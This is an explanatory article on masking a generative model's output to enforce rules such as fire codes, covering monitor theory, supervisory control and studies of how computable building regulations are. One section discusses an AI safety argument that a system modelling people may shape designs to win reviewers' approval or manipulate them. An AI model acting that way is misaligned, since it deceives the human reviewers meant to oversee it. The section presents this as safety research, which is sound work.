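# Masking a generator's output to enforce rules it does not know

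## How a mask enforces a rule that the generator does not know

Masking makes a generative model obey a rule while it is producing its output. A generator is any model that builds its output one step at a time, where a step may be a fragment of a word, a component on a chip or an action in a game. Before each step, a separate program lists the next steps that the rule allows, and the generator can only choose from that list, which is the mask. Software developers already use masks to make language models write well-formed code and data, a practice called constrained decoding.

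The generator needs no information about the rule, because the outside program applies it at every step. In principle, a design system could lay out a building that satisfies the fire code without having learned the code.

### One step under a mask

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, write the standard conversion as

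p(v) = exp(ℓ(v)) / Σ exp(ℓ(w)),

where ℓ(v) is the score of token v and the sum runs over all tokens w in the vocabulary. The system draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. A generator of floor plans can work in the same way, with tokens that stand for walls and doors.

The mask changes the generator's token scores before a token is drawn. It leaves the scores of allowed tokens unchanged and sets the scores of forbidden tokens to minus infinity. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so forbidden tokens get zero probability and add nothing to the softmax denominator. The probabilities of the allowed tokens therefore all grow by the same factor, so that they sum to one.

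Fire regulations offer a concrete case. Under Hong Kong's code, according to a reference answer in Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation*, doors serving a floor for more than 30 people must open in the direction of escape, and doors that swing both ways need upper view panels. Suppose that a generator is designing a restaurant for 80 patrons and has come to the main exit, with these (invented) probabilities:

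| Exit door | Generator's probability | Allowed | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens inward only | 0.50 | no | 0 |
| Opens outward only | 0.30 | yes | 0.75 |
| Swings both ways, with view panel | 0.10 | yes | 0.25 |
| Swings both ways, no view panel | 0.10 | no | 0 |

The two allowed doors have a total probability of 0.40, and dividing each door's probability by 0.40 gives 0.75 and 0.25. The mask has removed the most likely door, but the ratio between the other two is still three to one. The mask doesn't change the generator, so at the next restaurant the generator will again put half its probability on a door that opens the wrong way, and the mask will have to remove that door again.

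In running systems, the program that computes the mask is often called a completion engine. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop. The engine receives the sequence so far and the whole vocabulary, and checks for each token whether the sequence would still satisfy the constraints if that token were added. It returns a string with a 1 for each token that passes and a 0 for each that fails. The system sets the probability of the failing tokens to zero, then samples.

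Alpay and Senturk prove that masking is enough to enforce rules that take the form of a grammar. Their mask allows a token only if the extended output is a completable prefix, meaning that it still has some legal ending, and allows the signal to stop only when the output is already legal. Every output that stops therefore obeys the grammar, whatever the generator's probabilities were. The proof does not show that generation will stop or that the output will be good. They also point out that masking step by step does not, in general, give the same distribution as keeping only the generator's legal outputs.

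### Where the rule can live

A mask is one of three places to put a rule. The oldest idea for learning systems is to put the rule in the training. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models and Evaluating Retrieval Methods for Improved Question Answering* (2025), for example, trains language models further on building codes. The generator then holds the rule in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and no other component has to hold it. But training only makes violations less likely. If a well-trained generator breaks the rule at one step in a hundred, and the steps are independent, a design of 100 steps has no violations only about 37% of the time. Pasting the regulation into the prompt also makes violations less likely without ruling them out.

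With a mask, the outside program stores the rule and any facts about the unfinished design that the rule refers to (in the restaurant, the 80 patrons), so the generator doesn't need to know the rule. *Constrained LLM Generation over a Refinement Order of Grammar Fragments* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this approach from training and prompting by saying that its guarantee concerns "what the decoder can emit, not what the model prefers".

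In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with TileLang, a specialised language for programming fast numerical routines, a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, had to name a block of memory that the program had already declared. An ordinary grammar, which accepts any identifier in that position, allowed 32,451 tokens at the first step, and the model produced a name that did not exist. When the mask allowed only the declared names, the model could produce only names that existed, though it still chose which one to use. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a division of labour, in which a better model improves the choices the mask leaves open, such as the algorithm, but does not change the guarantee.

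The last place to put the rule is in a checker that runs after the generator has finished. In generate-and-test, the checker compares each complete output with the rule and discards the failures. The generator doesn't need the rule, and it won't receive it as long as only finished designs pass between the two. That condition is easy to break. In *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (2026), the evaluating components have access to two Chinese structural codes, one for concrete and one for steel. When a design fails a detailing check, the framework searches the codes and adds the relevant clause's number and an excerpt to the record of the violation. The framework also repairs designs, and one of its experiments measures what these citations contribute to the repair. Including them is sensible, since a designer who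 learns why a beam failed can fix it sooner. But if the excerpt reaches the model that makes the repair, that model has been given the rule.

Both a mask and a checker still require somebody who understands the regulation. Maninger and colleagues, who wanted language models to write correct requests to web services, had an easier case because most such services publish a machine-readable specification. A program could translate this automatically into patterns for the mask, and with the mask the models produced no illegal addresses, request methods or arguments. A fire code, however, is written in prose, and Qiu and colleagues report that even the Hong Kong Buildings Department may interpret the same provision in different ways. Whoever writes the mask has to choose one reading, and the mask will enforce that reading exactly, including any mistakes in it. A mask is also harder to write than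 a checker, because a mask has to evaluate unfinished designs.

### Why anyone would want an ignorant designer

One practical reason to enforce rules with a mask is that regulations differ from place to place and change over time, and it is easier to replace a mask than to retrain a model. Maninger and colleagues left further training out of their study partly because changes in the specifications can quickly make it obsolete. Qiu and colleagues thought it impractical to train a model for Hong Kong's fire code alone, given the cost and the narrow use. A model may also need less capacity and less data if it can leave a rule to the mask, as Kim (2026) argues in *Constraint-Aware Training*.

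A more ambitious reason comes from AI safety. *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), an essay by Kumar and Garrabrant, two researchers associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called for more work on advanced AI systems that contain no models of human beings. In its main example, an AI system proposes a mass transit network for a new city. Its operators first try it on made-up city data, and the proposals look reasonable and come with supporting arguments and metrics. The operators must then decide whether to go ahead with the real city.

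Kumar and Garrabrant answer that it depends on whether the system has learned what people approve of. If it has, its proposals will be partly good transit design and partly well suited to winning approval, and a human reviewer is badly placed to notice where the two differ. If it has not, the reviewer's good impression is better evidence that the network is good. They call this an independent audit and compare it to an exam, which is a fairer measure of students who studied the material than of students who studied past tests. They add that a system with an accurate model of people is close to one that manipulates them, so a bug in it could do more harm.

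A related proposal, STEM AI, would train a system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use tools that inspect its internal workings to verify that it is not modeling anything else. The hope is again that the system would lack the information needed to trick anyone. The restriction would make the system less useful, though it could still work on problems such as protein folding. The approach could also fail, because a system confined to technical problems might still build other models that are not confined.

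Both proposals concern models of people. Extending them to regulations is an inference, but a plausible one, because regulations contain a lot of information about people. The rule on exit doors, for example, exists because a crowd pressing towards an inward-opening door can trap itself. A generator trained on a whole fire code could learn how people behave in an emergency and what officials will approve. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that systems without human models are hard to put to use, and that somebody would have to turn useful tasks into well-specified ones that do not depend on knowledge of humans. A mask does a small part of that work by giving the generator a shorter list of doors without an explanation.

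A reviewer learns nothing by checking a masked design against the rule in its mask, because a correct mask guarantees a pass. An independent audit would have to test the rule's purpose, for instance by simulating an evacuation, and only in such a test could the generator's ignorance of the building code make the result more convincing. That ignorance will also be incomplete, because the task itself carries information about people. Kumar and Garrabrant note this about a transit system, which is for human use, and the same is true of a restaurant with 80 seats. How much a system learns about people probably depends more on the task than on the training method, and building design reveals more about people than physics does but less than marketing does.

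A general language model may have learned from the building code before anyone decided to withhold it, because these models train on enormous collections of public text, and building regulations are public documents.

Qiu and colleagues tested 12 language models on the Hong Kong fire code without including the code in the prompt. On 400 multiple-choice questions, the commercial models scored roughly 80 to 90% and the open-source models 66 to 79%. Architects and fire engineers then graded written answers from five of the models, and the average marks for accuracy ranged from 57 to 66 out of 100.

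These figures may overstate how well the models know the local text. Grok-4, which had the highest multiple-choice score, may have searched the web. Some questions also need little more than common sense about fire, such as whether an escape route may pass through a locked storeroom containing solvents. When the prompt no longer mentioned Hong Kong, no commercial model lost more than about six points and one gained two, which suggests that much of the score reflects general knowledge of fire safety. Even so, these models are not ignorant of fire safety, and newer ones probably know more. A mask would still guarantee that their designs obey the rule, but the safety argument needs a generator that is ignorant of the subject, and that would require training on much narrower material.

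### Testing what the generator knows

Rule knowledge is information about the rule contained in the generator itself, and masked output cannot reveal it. In Kim's example, only the first of three tokens is legal. One model assigns the tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and another assigns 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. After masking, both models output the first token with certainty, although the first model had given it six times the probability that the second did.

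One test of whether the generator knows the rule is therefore to switch the mask off. The usual measure is the unmasked validity rate, the share of outputs that obey the rule without the mask. A finer measure is the probability that the generator places on allowed options at a single step, which was 0.40 for the restaurant door. A low score on either measure does not prove that the generator lacks the rule. Zhang and colleagues found that a large model, working without a mask, wrote "T.Buffer" in every sample where TileLang uses "T.Tensor". They attributed such errors to habits carried over from a neighbouring language, and a model can have such a habit while also holding the correct rule in its weights. A generator can also score high without knowing the rule, if its ordinary designs rarely come close to breaking it.

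Researchers can also examine a generator's activations, the intermediate numbers it produces while computing its next step. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some fact from these activations, such as whether an inward-opening door is legal at this point. If the probe succeeds on designs it has not seen before, the activations contain the information, but the generator may not use it. For example, a generator has to keep track of a restaurant's size to place the tables, and a probe could predict whether the door is legal from the size alone. The probe's result is therefore meaningful only when compared with the result for a similar generator that was never exposed to the rule or its effects.

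The last test is to ask the generator to state the rule or use it in a different task, as Qiu and colleagues did with their questions. This suits language models, though their right answers may come from general knowledge, as some of those on fire safety probably did. A network that only places components on a chip cannot answer questions, but its developers could train it briefly to sort legal layouts from illegal ones and see whether it learns faster than a network trained from scratch.

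No published study appears to have combined a design generator that does not know a regulation, a mask that enforces it, and tests of what the generator has learned about it. Existing evidence covers parts of this arrangement and bears on three questions. Which rules can a program enforce one step at a time? How much does enforcement lower the quality of the designs and increase the computing needed to find them? How much of the rule does the generator learn anyway, from the masked outputs it learns from and the steps it finds blocked?

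## Proofs about which rules can be enforced one step at a time

A program can enforce a rule one step at a time if it can work out, before each step, which choices still leave a legal way to finish. A partial design can break no rules and still be impossible to complete, so checking only for violations so far is not enough. The proofs come from recent work on language models and from two older fields, computer security and factory control. They show that computing an exact mask takes little computation for some rules, but far more than checking a finished design for others.

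### Completable prefixes

Nagy, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ChopChop*, state the condition for any rule that a finished output either passes or fails. If ω is the output so far and Φ is the rule, then

completable(ω, Φ) = there exists an ω′ such that Φ(ωω′) is true,

where ωω′ is ω with the ending ω′ attached. A monitor is a program that tests prefixes for this condition, and the mask consists of the next steps whose resulting prefixes the monitor accepts. The monitor is sound if every prefix that it accepts is completable. It is complete if it accepts every completable prefix.

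An unsound monitor lets the generator reach dead ends, which are partial outputs that have broken no rule yet but cannot be completed legally. An incomplete monitor rules out some legal designs. If the monitor is both sound and complete, the generator never gets stuck, because a partial output that can be completed is either already legal or has at least one next step that keeps it completable.

Nagy and colleagues give the example of a language model that must write a sum of odd numbers with an even total. If the model has written "1+2", the mask blocks a plus sign, because that would make the even number 2 one of the terms. The mask allows another digit, since the model could still write "1+221". A checker that treated "1+2" as finished would have rejected it for containing an even number. Judging a prefix by its violations so far can therefore be too strict as well as too lenient.

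Their system builds a finite description of every program that could begin with the prefix. Functions called pruners then remove the programs that break the rule. In the example, one pruner removes sums that contain even numbers and another removes odd totals. If any program is left, the prefix is completable.

If outputs have a maximum length, a program could in principle try every ending and so compute an exact mask for any rule it can check. But with 1,000 options per step and 20 steps to go, there are 10⁶⁰ endings. Without a maximum length, even unlimited computing time may not be enough. Nagy and colleagues note that the problem is undecidable in general, which means no program can settle every case, even if one can check any finished output against the rule.

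### Monitors that halt, withhold or disable

The security theory began with Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), which analysed monitors that follow a running program and halt it when it is about to break a policy. Halting is a cruder intervention than masking. Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that nothing bad ever happens. More exactly, a rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it does so irreparably after a finite number of steps. A ban on combustible cladding is a safety property for a generator that never erases anything, because no later step can remove a banned panel. A requirement for two exits is not a safety property, because a plan with one exit can still gain another.

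The restriction arises because the program might stop at any point, so whatever it has done by then must already be legal. A half-finished building isn't legal, so a monitor that can only halt the program is little use for design. A mask can do more because stopping is one of the steps it can forbid. In one of Schneider's examples, a customer has paid for a service. A monitor can prevent the seller's program from doing anything except deliver, but it can't guarantee delivery, because the program can stop. A mask could forbid the program to stop before it delivers, just as it could forbid a design generator to stop before the plan has two exits.

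*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) showed that monitors can enforce more rules if they can withhold actions. The paper's edit automaton suppresses an action while the program carries on as if the action had happened, then releases the stored actions once the whole sequence is legal. It can therefore enforce rules that are not safety properties, such as one requiring any program that does anything to eventually perform an audit. If all runs are finite, an edit automaton can enforce every rule that a program can check, provided that doing nothing is legal.

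For a building design, this result describes generate-and-test, so it doesn't settle the matter for masks. The automaton would withhold the drawing until it was legal, and if that never happened, it would output nothing. Withholding also requires that the steps have no outside effects, so it could work for a floor plan on a computer but not for a robot pouring concrete. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't wait for the reply to an email before deciding whether to send it.

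Some rules can't be enforced by any monitor that handles one run at a time. Ligatti and colleagues mention a policy requiring a system's cryptographic keys to follow a uniform distribution across all its runs. No single run can satisfy or break such a policy, so a mask can't enforce it either.

The closest match to a mask comes from control engineering. In the 1980s Ramadge and Wonham developed a theory of systems that move from event to event, such as a factory in which machines start jobs, finish them and break down. They call the factory the plant and treat it as a generator of strings of events. A second system, the supervisor, follows the string so far and disables some of the possible next events, but does not choose among the rest. *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989) marks certain strings as completed tasks and calls a system nonblocking, or free of dead ends, if every string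 it can produce is the start of a completed task.

A supervisor could obey most rules by disabling everything it can, so the theory looks for the least restrictive supervisor. Ramadge and Wonham's *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987) reduced the question of whether a supervisor exists to finding the largest set of legal strings that a supervisor could maintain. A history of the field, Wonham, Cai and Rudie's *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (2018), reports that a single largest set always exists if the supervisor can observe every event. An algorithm can find this set in time polynomial in the number of states in the description of legal behaviour.

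The theory also allows for uncontrollable events, such as the passage of time, which the supervisor cannot disable. Schneider notes that a monitor can limit how many program steps a user waits for a resource, but not how many seconds, because it can't stop the clock. A design generator working alone has no uncontrollable events, since the mask can forbid any of its steps. The least restrictive nonblocking supervisor is then the exact mask, which allows a step if and only if the result is completable. If a client can change the brief halfway through, however, the mask must leave a legal ending for every change the client might make.

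### From approved materials to room layouts

The easiest rules to enforce by masking are those that fix a vocabulary. If a building code lists the approved insulation materials, the mask allows the same materials every time the generator chooses insulation, and the program doesn't need to remember earlier choices. A material's name may take several tokens, so the mask might have to allow "wool" and forbid "board" after "mineral", but the program can decide this from a table of the approved names.

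A monitor needs a small memory to enforce rules about order. Schneider's example is a policy that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. His monitor has two states, one for before the first read and one for after. A rule that a pipe must pass a pressure test before anyone insulates it also needs two states. For any rule with a finite number of states, a program can work backwards from the legal endings and label each state that can reach one. At each step, the mask then allows only moves to labelled states.

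The number of states multiplies as a system gains components. Wonham and colleagues give the example of a workcell with ten machines of five states each, which has 5¹⁰ states in total, or about ten million. A program can easily store the current state as ten small numbers, but working backwards through all the combinations is much harder.

Rules about nested structures are more complex. A digital building model may contain floors that contain rooms that contain fittings, and the generator has to close each element before the one around it. The textbook example is the set of strings with some number of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s. A fixed number of states is not enough to track arbitrarily deep nesting, so the program uses a stack, adding an entry when an element opens and removing it when the element closes. Context-free grammars describe rules of this type, and monitors for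 them can be both sound and complete.

Alpay and Senturk prove that equivalent grammars always give the same mask, but the running time depends on how the grammar is written. They compare two grammars that both accept every string of *a*'s and *b*'s. The work per step is constant with one and grows with the square of the number of steps so far with the other. The second grammar is slower because it allows a huge number of ways to analyse the same string, and the program keeps a record of them even though the mask never forbids anything.

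A context-free grammar can't express a rule that refers to earlier choices, such as one requiring every door in the door schedule to appear on the plan. Zhang and colleagues prove this for program code, where every name has to match an earlier declaration. If a grammar could enforce the match, it could also recognise strings in which an arbitrary word appears twice with a separator between the copies, and no context-free grammar can do that.

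Zhang and colleagues solve this by rebuilding the grammar during generation as new declarations appear. This method produced the mask of declared names in the TileLang experiments. They also prove that no finite collection of grammars prepared in advance, each with its own fixed set of names, can do the same job. Any such collection will sometimes allow a name that does not exist or block the generator when a legal name is available. Rebuilding the grammar takes little computation, because the program only has to look up the names declared so far.

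Running totals are the first case in which a simple check of violations so far leads to dead ends. Suppose that a restaurant may have at most 300 m² of floor area and must have a dining room of at least 150 m², a kitchen of at least 60, toilets of at least 30 and a store of at least 20. The generator draws them in that order. One mask only prevents the total from exceeding 300. Another also keeps a reserve for the compulsory rooms still to come, so that the largest permitted area for the next room is

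300 − (area already used) − (minimum area of the rooms after this one).

The table follows a design produced under the mask that has no reserve.

| Room | Minimum (m²) | Largest area without a reserve | Largest area with a reserve | Area drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dining room | 150 | 300 | 190 | 180 |
| Kitchen | 60 | 120 | 70 | 90 |
| Toilets | 30 | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| Store | 20 | 0 | 0 | none possible |

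When the generator draws a kitchen of 90 m², the total is 270 m² and the design has broken no rule. But the toilets and the store need 50 m² and only 30 m² are left, so the design is already in a dead end. The mask with a reserve would have limited the kitchen to 70 m², and with that mask the generator can always finish. The reserve adds one subtraction per step.

The example also shows why masks for separate rules are hard to combine. The area limit alone never causes a dead end, since the generator could stop at any total up to 300. The list of compulsory rooms alone never causes one either, since without an area limit the generator can always add what is missing. An exact mask for each rule would allow the 90 m² kitchen, and so would both masks together. Two of Schneider's halting monitors running side by side enforce both policies, because halting is always an acceptable response. But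 Wonham and colleagues report that supervisors designed for separate rules can block each other, and that ruling this out takes exponential computation in general. Somebody who writes one mask for each clause of a building code therefore can't assume that the masks will work together.

A limit on the length of the output causes the same problem. If the generator has opened five nested elements and has four steps left, it can't close them all, even though every step so far followed the grammar. The mask has to reserve one step for every open element.

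When rules involve geometry, reserving enough total space can fail to ensure that a design can be finished. Suppose that rooms with lengths of 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 metres must fit along the corridors of two floors, each 15 metres long. The rooms total 30 metres, exactly the space available. If the generator puts the 8-metre and 6-metre rooms on the first floor, one metre is left there and 15 metres are left on the second. The remaining rooms total 16 metres, so a check of total space would pass. But the design cannot be finished, because no room fits into the one metre left on the first floor. The only legal layout puts the 8-metre and 7-metre rooms together on one floor, so an exact mask must forbid putting any other room with the 8-metre room from the start.

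Deciding whether a list of rooms fits on two equal floors with no space to spare is the partition problem, which is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. An exact mask would have to solve the partition problem at the first step, whereas checking a finished layout takes only a few additions.

NP-hardness describes the worst case, and many real cases are manageable. Five rooms can be assigned to two floors in only 32 ways. If the lengths are whole numbers of moderate size, a program can also handle many rooms on two floors by keeping a table of the total lengths it can reach. No comparable method is known when the number of floors can also grow, and real rooms also have widths and shapes.

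A limit on escape distance can be equally hard to enforce while a plan is unfinished. Once the plan is finished, a program can quickly compute the shortest route from each room to an exit. But if the walls are in place and the generator still has several exits to add, deciding whether some arrangement of them would bring every room within the limit is a form of the k-centre problem, which is also NP-hard. A computer can try all 658,008 ways to place 5 exits in 40 possible positions, but there are more than 10²⁷ ways to place 20 exits in 200 positions, which is too many to try.

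### Choosing the order of the steps

The escape-distance rule is much easier to enforce if the generator places the exits and doors first and adds walls and furniture afterwards. An added wall can lengthen an escape route but never shorten it. Once a room is too far from an exit, it stays too far, so the limit is now a safety property. The mask can compute the distances after each possible wall and forbid the walls that push a room over the limit. If this is the only rule, the generator never reaches a dead end, because it can always stop adding walls.

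The same is true of references. Zhang and colleagues' method works because declarations come before the references to them. If a door schedule came before the plan, the mask would have no list of doors to allow. It could allow any door number, record the numbers used, and block the end of the output until the plan contained all those doors. That would enforce the rule, but it would commit the generator to including doors before it had found places for them.

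Order can also determine which part of the design a rule restricts. The Hong Kong provision on exit doors applies to floors for more than 30 people. If the generator sets the capacity at 80 and then draws the door, the mask removes doors that open inwards. If it draws the door first, an exact mask has to allow an inward-opening door, because the design can still be completed legally with a capacity of 30 or fewer. If the generator chooses that door, the mask later limits the capacity to 30. Both orders give legal restaurants, but the second restaurant would be too small for a client who needs 80 seats. If the brief requires 80 seats, the mask has to include that requirement from the beginning, since no design with an inward-opening door can then be completed legally.

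The generator may not work well in the order that suits the mask. A language model writes from left to right, and its training text may put the door schedule before the plan. Changing the order could require it to write documents unlike any it was trained on.

### When an exact mask costs too much

One fallback is to enforce a stricter rule that is easier to mask. Schneider observes that a monitor for a stricter policy also enforces the original one, but forbids some legal runs and, in the extreme case, would forbid all runs. In the two-floor example, the mask could require the spare length to be at least as great as the longest room, which would make dead ends impossible. If a room of length *r* fitted on neither floor, both gaps would be shorter than *r*, so they would total less than 2*r*. But the gaps must total at least 2*r*, because together they hold the room itself and the spare length,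 which is at least *r*.

For two 15-metre floors and a longest room of 8 metres, this stricter rule limits the rooms to a total of 22 metres. The mask is now easy to compute, but it excludes the legal layout that fills both floors. A conservative mask should also be exact for the stricter rule it enforces, because a monitor that rejects every doubtful prefix can leave the generator with no permitted next step, even when its partial design could still be completed.

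Another fallback is to allow doubtful steps and go back when they fail. Nagy and colleagues describe a general algorithm that keeps a list of partial outputs. It takes one from the list and discards it if the monitor shows that it can't be completed. Otherwise, it adds every one-step continuation of that output to the list. If the monitor is complete, the algorithm never discards a legal design, but its running time has no useful limit. A bad choice at the second step may cause no visible problem until the fiftieth, and the algorithm may try a great many endings before it returns to the second step. Going back is also impossible if the steps have already had effects outside the computer.

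The algorithm also checks each finished output against the rule itself and returns it only if it passes. Nagy and colleagues prove that every returned output is therefore legal, even if the monitor is unsound. They rely on this result to make language models write well-typed programs in a subset of TypeScript, a programming language that checks whether operations suit the data they act on. No monitor can be both sound and complete for that problem, so theirs is complete and sometimes accepts a prefix that has no legal ending. With the final check, however, the algorithm is no longer guaranteed to return an output. The procedure becomes more like generate-and-test as the monitor gets weaker.

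Zhang and colleagues' system has a fallback that can remove the system's guarantee. If the list of legal names is empty, the system can switch to a looser grammar that accepts any identifier, so the generator can again refer to something that does not exist. This would be a poor choice for a fire code. A system with a final check would catch the bad reference and could report that it had found no legal design.

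## Studies of regulatory texts: how many clauses are simple enough to mask

The proofs assume a rule that a program can evaluate, but building codes are written in prose. Since the 1960s, engineers have tried to turn that prose into programs that check finished designs, and several researchers have counted how many clauses can be converted this way. Their counts set an upper limit on how many clauses a mask can enforce exactly, because exact enforcement requires a program that can tell whether a finished design obeys the clause.

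Most of this work relies on building information models, which represent doors, walls and rooms as digital objects with properties such as width and material. A clause is easy to check when the model records the property that the clause restricts, harder when a program has to calculate the property, and hardest when an expert has to judge it.

### Sorting clauses by the data they need

*Classification of rules for automated BIM rule checking development* (Solihin and Eastman, 2015) divides rules into four classes by the data a checker needs. *A knowledge representation approach in BIM rule requirement analysis* (Solihin and Eastman, 2016) works through examples of the first three classes.

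Rules in class 1 use data that the model already contains. For example, a rule may require room names to come from an agreed list, and a mask can enforce this by offering only the names on the list.

Class 2 rules need simple calculations. A Singapore regulation forbids discharge pipes in places where they could be a hazard, such as above a water tank or an electrical transformer. The checker draws an imaginary box below each pipe and looks for tanks and transformers inside it. Solihin and Eastman point out that starting from the tanks and building the boxes upwards is quicker, because a building has fewer tanks than pipes. A mask would need both versions, so that it can block pipes above existing tanks and tanks below existing pipes.

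Class 3 rules need a larger model of the building than the designer supplied. Under the International Building Code, a model code used in the United States, a fully open door may take up no more than 7 inches of the required width of an escape route, and a door in any position no more than half of that width. The checker has to construct the space the door sweeps through, find the rooms that empty through the door, and work out the required width from the number of people in them.

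Class 4 rules require a "proof of solution", which means someone must show that the design achieves a result, for instance by working through a hypothetical case.

*A Text Classification-Based Approach for Evaluating and Enhancing the Machine Interpretability* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) sorts clauses from Chinese codes by a similar scheme and gives counts. A clause is easy if the building model contains the data needed to check it, as for a minimum wall height of 2 metres, or if a program can calculate that data, as for the distance between two exits. Clauses of medium difficulty prescribe a method, such as natural ventilation, or refer to a table, a formula or another clause. Hard clauses state general aims, define terms, or deal with matters outside the design, such as maintenance.

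Experts labelled 1,350 sentences, which the researchers used to train a language model to classify the rest. The classifier scored 93.6% on test clauses by F1, a measure that penalises both missed and mistaken labels. This score may be slightly inflated because some test clauses could be near-copies of training clauses. Before splitting the data, the researchers had made 100 extra clauses by changing numbers or comparisons in existing ones.

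Zheng and colleagues report an average interpretability of 34.40% across 26 basic codes with 14,498 clauses, close to the 34% from an earlier manual evaluation that they cite. This average is a score in which each easy clause earns one point, each medium clause half a point and each hard clause nothing. It is therefore not the share of clauses that a computer could interpret, although their conclusion describes it that way. A code with only medium clauses, for example, would score 50%.

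In the Chinese fire code for building design, the classifier rated 473 of the 1,004 sentences as easy, 276 as medium and 255 as hard. The easy sentences make up 47% of the total, but the code's score on the same scale, which counts each medium sentence as half, is (473 + 138) / 1,004, or 61%.

Of the eight fields that Zheng and colleagues compared, fire protection scored highest, at 58.64% for the basic national codes, while the code for "intelligence" (the building's information systems) scored 10.76%. A larger set of 62 national fire codes averaged 36.40%, so even within one field the result depends heavily on which documents are counted.

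### Sorting clauses by their wording

Other studies looked at how directly a clause states what it requires. In *Experiences on Converting Interpretative Regulations into Computable Rules*, Hjelseth (2012) found 680 rules in ISO 21542, an international standard on making buildings accessible to disabled people. He classed 383 of them, which he gives as 57%, as "transcribe" rules, which a programmer can write directly as computable rules. Another 26% were "transform" rules, which state a goal that somebody must first replace with a measurable quantity. The remaining 17% were "transfer" rules, which he left to a professional.

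In the rules that need to be transformed, Hjelseth suggests replacing "slip-resistant" with a friction coefficient and "well illuminated" with a minimum light level. His table gives each value as *x*, so someone still has to choose the number. A mask would then enforce that number, which may be stricter or laxer than the standard was meant to be.

Someone encoding a clause can get even the direction of the limit wrong. One clause requires a powered door to wait for "sufficient time" before it closes, so that people can pass safely and the door can detect anyone lying in its path. Hjelseth's table lists this as a maximum time in seconds, although the clause seems to need a minimum. A mask built from that entry would allow a door that closes immediately.

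The results also vary greatly within the standard. Hjelseth could transcribe 20 of the 25 rules on stairs but none of the 11 on fire safety and evacuation. Hjelseth could transcribe 66% of the mandatory rules, which are the only ones a mask has to enforce, compared with 44% of the recommendations.

*The application of automated rule checking to existing UK building regulations* (Malsane, 2015) sorts the 137 clauses of the official fire safety guidance for houses in England and Wales into three groups. Declarative clauses, which are clear and readily checkable, make up 27 (20%). One of them calls for at least one smoke alarm on every storey. Another 64 (47%) are informative clauses, which need interpretation, such as a call for escape routes "of sufficient number and capacity". The remaining 46 (34%) are unsuitable for automatic checking. Some of these are commentary, such as the remark that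 fires don't normally start in two places at once.

These categories are not firm. An earlier chapter of Malsane's thesis gives different counts for the same guidance: 35 declarative clauses, 32 informative ones and 60 others. One clause puts smoke alarms between bedrooms and the places where fires are most likely to start. The thesis lists it as declarative, but elsewhere uses it as an example of wording that people can interpret in different ways.

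Zhang and El-Gohary, in *Clustering-based Approach for Building Code Computability Analysis*, replaced such judgements with measurements of each sentence. Their corpus was 6,608 sentences from the International Building Code and the amendments made by Champaign, a city in Illinois. They measured how long and how deeply nested each sentence was. They also recorded whether it named an attribute to check, gave a quantity, restricted the requirement to certain cases, or referred to another text. An algorithm then grouped similar sentences, which led to 12 types. Each group received a score,

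computability = 1 − ½ (syntactic complexity + semantic complexity),

where both complexities run from 0 to 1. Syntactic complexity is higher for long, nested sentences. Semantic complexity is higher if the attribute or quantity is missing and if the sentence contains restrictions or references.

The sentence types that Zhang and El-Gohary rated "moderately high" or better account for 32.6% of the sentences. The simplest quantitative sentences, such as one that sets a minimum height of 80 inches for door openings, make up only 2.8%.

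The score measures how easily software can read a sentence, which matters less if a person writes the mask. A short ban on louvers belongs to a type that scores 0.84. A rule limiting dead-end corridors to 50 feet in certain kinds of building with sprinklers belongs to a type that scores 0.17, but a programmer could write it in a few lines. The score can also be too high, because it doesn't account for how vague a term is. Zhang and El-Gohary acknowledge that "structural integrity" is harder to interpret than "height" and leave the problem to future work.

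| Study | Text | Method | Share in the easiest groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hjelseth | Accessibility standard, 680 rules | Manual | 57% |
| Malsane | Fire guidance for houses in England and Wales, 137 clauses | Manual | 20% |
| Zhang and El-Gohary | International Building Code and amendments, 6,608 sentences | Clustering | 33% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Chinese fire code for building design, 1,004 sentences | Trained classifier | 47% |

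Zheng and colleagues also cite figures of 14% for requirements in South Korean requests for building proposals and 47% for British regulations on healthcare building design.

The shares differ partly because the researchers counted different things. Hjelseth counted only statements that require or recommend something, whereas the other corpora in the table include definitions or commentary, which nobody needs to enforce. Excluding the 185 definitions and "other" clauses raises the Chinese fire code's easy share from 47% to 58%, and excluding the 46 unsuitable clauses raises Malsane's from 20% to 30%. A computer could therefore check a little over half of the requirements in the most suitable texts without further interpretation, but less than a third in others.

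### Errors in turning clauses into code

Even when a computer could check a clause, writing the program to do so takes more knowledge than the text supplies. Drawing on the development of CORENET ePlanCheck, Singapore's national system for checking building plans, Solihin and Eastman report that interpreting a rule could take up to 30% of the time needed to implement it. Some rules went through several revisions because the reviewers read them differently, and meaning was often lost when analysts handed their documents to software developers.

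Solihin and Eastman give the example of a hospital design rule that requires all patient rooms to be visible from the nurse station. To make the rule computable, they suggest limiting it to rooms on the same floor as the station and tracing lines of sight through doors, windows and other openings. The program then calculates how much of each room's volume is visible. None of these details are in the original rule, and neither is how much of a room must be visible.

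Automatic translation saves some labour but introduces errors. Zheng and colleagues tested a system in which a neural network labels the parts of a clause and a grammar assembles them into a structure that can be turned into a rule. Experts accepted the results for 679 (68%) of the 1,004 sentences of the Chinese fire code. When the researchers first removed the 255 sentences that their classifier rated as hard, the system succeeded on 539 (72%) of the remaining 749.

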